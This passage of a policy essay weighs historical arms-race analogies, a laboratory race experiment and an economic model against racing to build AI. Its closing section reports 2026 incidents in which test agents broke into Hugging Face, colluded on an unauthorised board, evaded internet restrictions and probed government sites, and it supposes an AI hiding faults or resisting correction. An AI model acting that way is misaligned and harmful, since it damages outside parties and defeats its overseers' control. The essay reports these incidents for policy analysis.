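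The five rest on different assumptions, so someone who rejects one still has to consider the others. If racing added 2 percentage points to each, and they were independent, it would add about 10 points in total. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be justified against a rival that is certain to race, but they argue that such certainty is implausible and that a country's own behaviour affects whether its rival races.

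Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, identify three dangers of racing: being overtaken, triggering a war, and losing control of AI. They point out that at most one country can win, and that it might not be the United States. On the risk of war, they argue that AI capabilities are harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side could misjudge who is ahead. In 1960, American agencies disagreed by a factor of four about the number of Soviet launchers, even though launchers are large and satellites can photograph them.

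Rendall and colleagues also report James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear weapons even against superintelligence. If he is right, pre-emptive war is less likely, but so is the total victory that makes racing seem necessary.

The critics' weakest point is their proposed alternative of cooperation, perhaps backed by deterrence. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under the control of an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it, apparently seeing it as a way to preserve American dominance.

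### Objections to the comparison

Gibbons argues that the nuclear comparison is misdirecting AI policy, and wants the government to have more time to address the threats from advanced AI. She quotes two experts who say that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to the public release of a powerful AI model. This difference matters when drawing lessons from the Manhattan Project, because the government that rushed the bomb could still decide whether to use it, whereas a company that releases a model leaves many decisions about its use to its users.

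The historian Adam Tooze (*Against historic normalization*, 2026) thinks people choose histories with reassuring endings. They invoke the nuclear arms race partly because governments managed it and the West won the Cold War, which is close to survivorship bias.

He also argues that the AI race differs in its political economy, citing a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. A programme that investors depend on may be harder to slow when the evidence about a rival changes. But the Manhattan Project did not slow down either, so financial pressure would worsen an existing problem.

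Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz finds that a comparison can be useful even when the technologies differ, for example by showing why a policy failed. On this view, the historical cases are better for finding weak points in a plan than for estimating its chance of success.

### Five premises

Anyone who infers from past successes that racing to build AI would be worthwhile has to believe five things about AI.

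| Premise | Cases that support it | Cases that count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The rival is real | German bombers in 1940; the American bomb, as Soviet leaders saw it in 1945 | The German bomb; the missile gap |
| Arriving first brings a lasting gain | The water-cooled reactor, whose early lead shaped civil nuclear power | The American nuclear monopoly, which lasted four years |
| Faults can be repaired in service | Liberty ships; the Typhoon | DDT and asbestos, whose harm appeared late |
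| Money can replace safety | Operation Warp Speed; the *Nautilus* | The nuclear-powered bomber, which never flew |
| One failure would be recoverable | Every case here, so far | None, because an unrecoverable failure would leave nobody to record it |

China is competing in AI, but the relevant question is whether it would accept much greater danger to reach AGI first. Rendall and colleagues write that it "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way, but they also co-wrote the later paper with Rendall, so the two opinions are not independent. In September 2026, after President Xi's visit to Washington, the United States announced an AI-incident channel and a dialogue on superintelligence, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Both are weak evidence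 about China's intentions either way.

The case of the atomic bomb supports starting under uncertainty, but it also supports deciding in advance what evidence would justify slowing down. Anyone who cites it as a precedent for racing to build AI should therefore say what evidence about China would change their mind.

The historical cases give little support to the idea that racing would secure a lasting lead. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* argues that the bomb brought the United States great influence and then an arms race. President Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at between one in three and even. Hatz reports that Toby Ord concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that ideas would leak even under security as tight as Los Alamos's, keeping rivals close behind.

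Supporters can answer that AI might improve itself so fast that a lead of a few months would be enough. None of the cases tests this, because none of the technologies could speed up its own development. Getting the vaccines a month earlier was worth a great deal, but for a different reason, since the United States was not trying to beat anyone to them. If AGI cured diseases, getting it early would have similar value, but that is a reason to want AGI soon, not to fear a rival's AGI.

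The Liberty ships support the argument for racing in one respect, because the yards corrected the design during production. An AI company can correct or withdraw a model on its own servers faster than a yard can rebuild a ship. But the ships cracked one at a time, while every copy of a model has the same fault. An AI system that pursued its own goals might also hide a fault or resist correction.

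The cases in which extra money sped up the work weaken the argument for accepting danger, and AI is well funded. According to AI Frontiers, investors in Stargate, a data-centre venture announced in 2025, promised between $100 billion and $500 billion, compared with about $30 billion in today's money for the Manhattan Project. But money improves safety only if companies spend it on safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a press report that OpenAI broke a commitment to give a fifth of its secured computing power to its alignment team. AI companies also need an equivalent of Rickover's desert test site.

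The last premise matters most, but the cases provide the least evidence about it. If a failure of advanced AI could be permanent, an average of past results is the wrong guide, because after every accident in these cases the country could still investigate and try again. Supporters of racing can reply that domination by a dictatorship with AGI could be permanent too, and neither side can settle this from history.

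### A race in the laboratory

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* offers some evidence on how people behave when they have a real rival. The researchers recruited 338 people online, each playing a company in a two-company race. A safe move advanced a company one step, and an unsafe move advanced it one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and nine on average. The company in the lead at the end won 100 points, and companies that tied split them. A winner who had made an unsafe move in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the group. A winner who had made unsafe moves less often had a proportionally smaller chance.

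The payoffs create a trust dilemma in the two riskier groups. In the 60% group, if we compare only the two simplest plans, always safe and always unsafe, the better plan is whichever one the rival uses. Against a rival who always plays safe, playing safe earns an average of 50 + 9 = 59 points, and playing unsafe earns (100 + 21.6) × 0.4 = 48.6. Against a rival who always plays unsafe, playing safe earns 5.4 and playing unsafe earns (50 + 18) × 0.4 = 27.2. In the 10% group, playing unsafe is better against either rival.

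Both predictions that the researchers registered in advance failed. People did not play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The findings about rivalry come from later exploratory analysis, so they need to be replicated.

The clearest result was that people copied each other. For a player who was level and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. The effect in the title was weaker. After a round in which both had played safe, players who were behind were more likely to play unsafe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two full analyses (*p* = 0.048, against 0.113 in the other). After a player's own unsafe move, the pattern disappeared or reversed.

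This supports the critics' claim that one country's racing can provoke another's. But in this game an unsafe player endangered nobody else.

### When one lab's accident harms them all

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026) models three competing AI companies and assumes that a catastrophe at one destroys the value of all three. In the model, each company gets the full benefit of arriving early, including a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but counts only a third of the danger its speed adds.

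The model asks how much danger an extra month of delay must remove before anyone accepts it. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over time. If one rule sets the pace for all the companies, the delay is worth accepting when it removes more than the monthly discount rate, *r* = 0.25%. A company that is racing requires

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π* = 0.75% + 7.5% ≈ 8.3%

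where *N* is the number of companies, *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value, and *κ* is how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning it. Racing companies therefore refuse delays that would be good for all of them together.

| | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 18 months | 75% |
| A common rule that delays arrival by at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |
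| A common rule with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

The figures for racing come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not estimates of the real danger, so the mechanism is more useful than the numbers. In the historical false races, better intelligence about the rival would have removed the reason for haste. In Gan's model, the rivals are real and judge each other correctly, yet they still go faster than they would if they decided together. If one company slows down alone, the others slow down by less, so most of the risk remains. Forcing all three companies to devote five times as much of their computing power to safety lowers the risk from 75% to only about 54%, partly because they respond by racing faster.

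Supporters of racing have two good objections to Gan's model. It leaves out foreign rivals, so it cannot show whether American companies should slow down if Chinese ones do not. It also assumes that safety knowledge grows with time, so that each year of work cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of its previous level. If waiting taught researchers nothing, delay would only prolong the exposure, and even a common rule would not slow development in the model. Whether researchers can learn to control powerful AI before they build it is therefore one of the main points the two sides need to settle.

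### What the pauses of 2026 cost

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026). OpenAI's test environment was therefore less isolated than Rickover's desert test site.

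OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers on 20 July. On 18 August it said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. *Path to Astra* (2026) states that OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. If that hold began no earlier than 20 July, it lasted at most 39 days.

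The formula for net time gained gives a rough idea of which shortcuts would have been worth taking. If properly isolating the agents would have taken two days (an invented figure), skipping it would have been worthwhile on time alone if it added less than a 14% chance of a two-week halt, or less than a 5% chance of a 39-day one. These halts are short compared with the 18 to 32 months that followed fatal spaceflight accidents, but nobody died and the company decided for itself when to resume. Other work continued, so the delay to OpenAI's programme was probably shorter than the halt.

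Another problem arose 23 days after the large run was allowed to proceed. On 20 September, an agent in training evaded internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. By 25 September, OpenAI had announced a much broader pause, covering other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press instead linked this pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, so in early October the length of the pause and the total time lost were unknown.

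On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. This delay differs from the others because the tests found the fault before the public got the model. Haste caused the delay only if slower development would have produced a model that passed.

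These events are early evidence that failures of control can delay AI companies. They are weak evidence that shortcuts caused the failures, because a test can be set up wrongly even when a company isn't rushing. Anthropic, a competitor, also disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. To estimate how often such a setup fails, outsiders would need to know how many similar tests ended without a breach.

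On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down and promised independent auditors permanent access to his company's systems. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within an hour. Executives who ask to slow down after damaging incidents may have concluded that rushing is not worthwhile, but they may also want rules that hold back competitors. Vice President JD Vance called the companies' requests for regulation a Trojan horse.

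On 29 September Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits. Gan points out that it carries no penalties and does not address how fast the companies develop AI. OpenAI can still end its pause when it judges its safeguards good enough.
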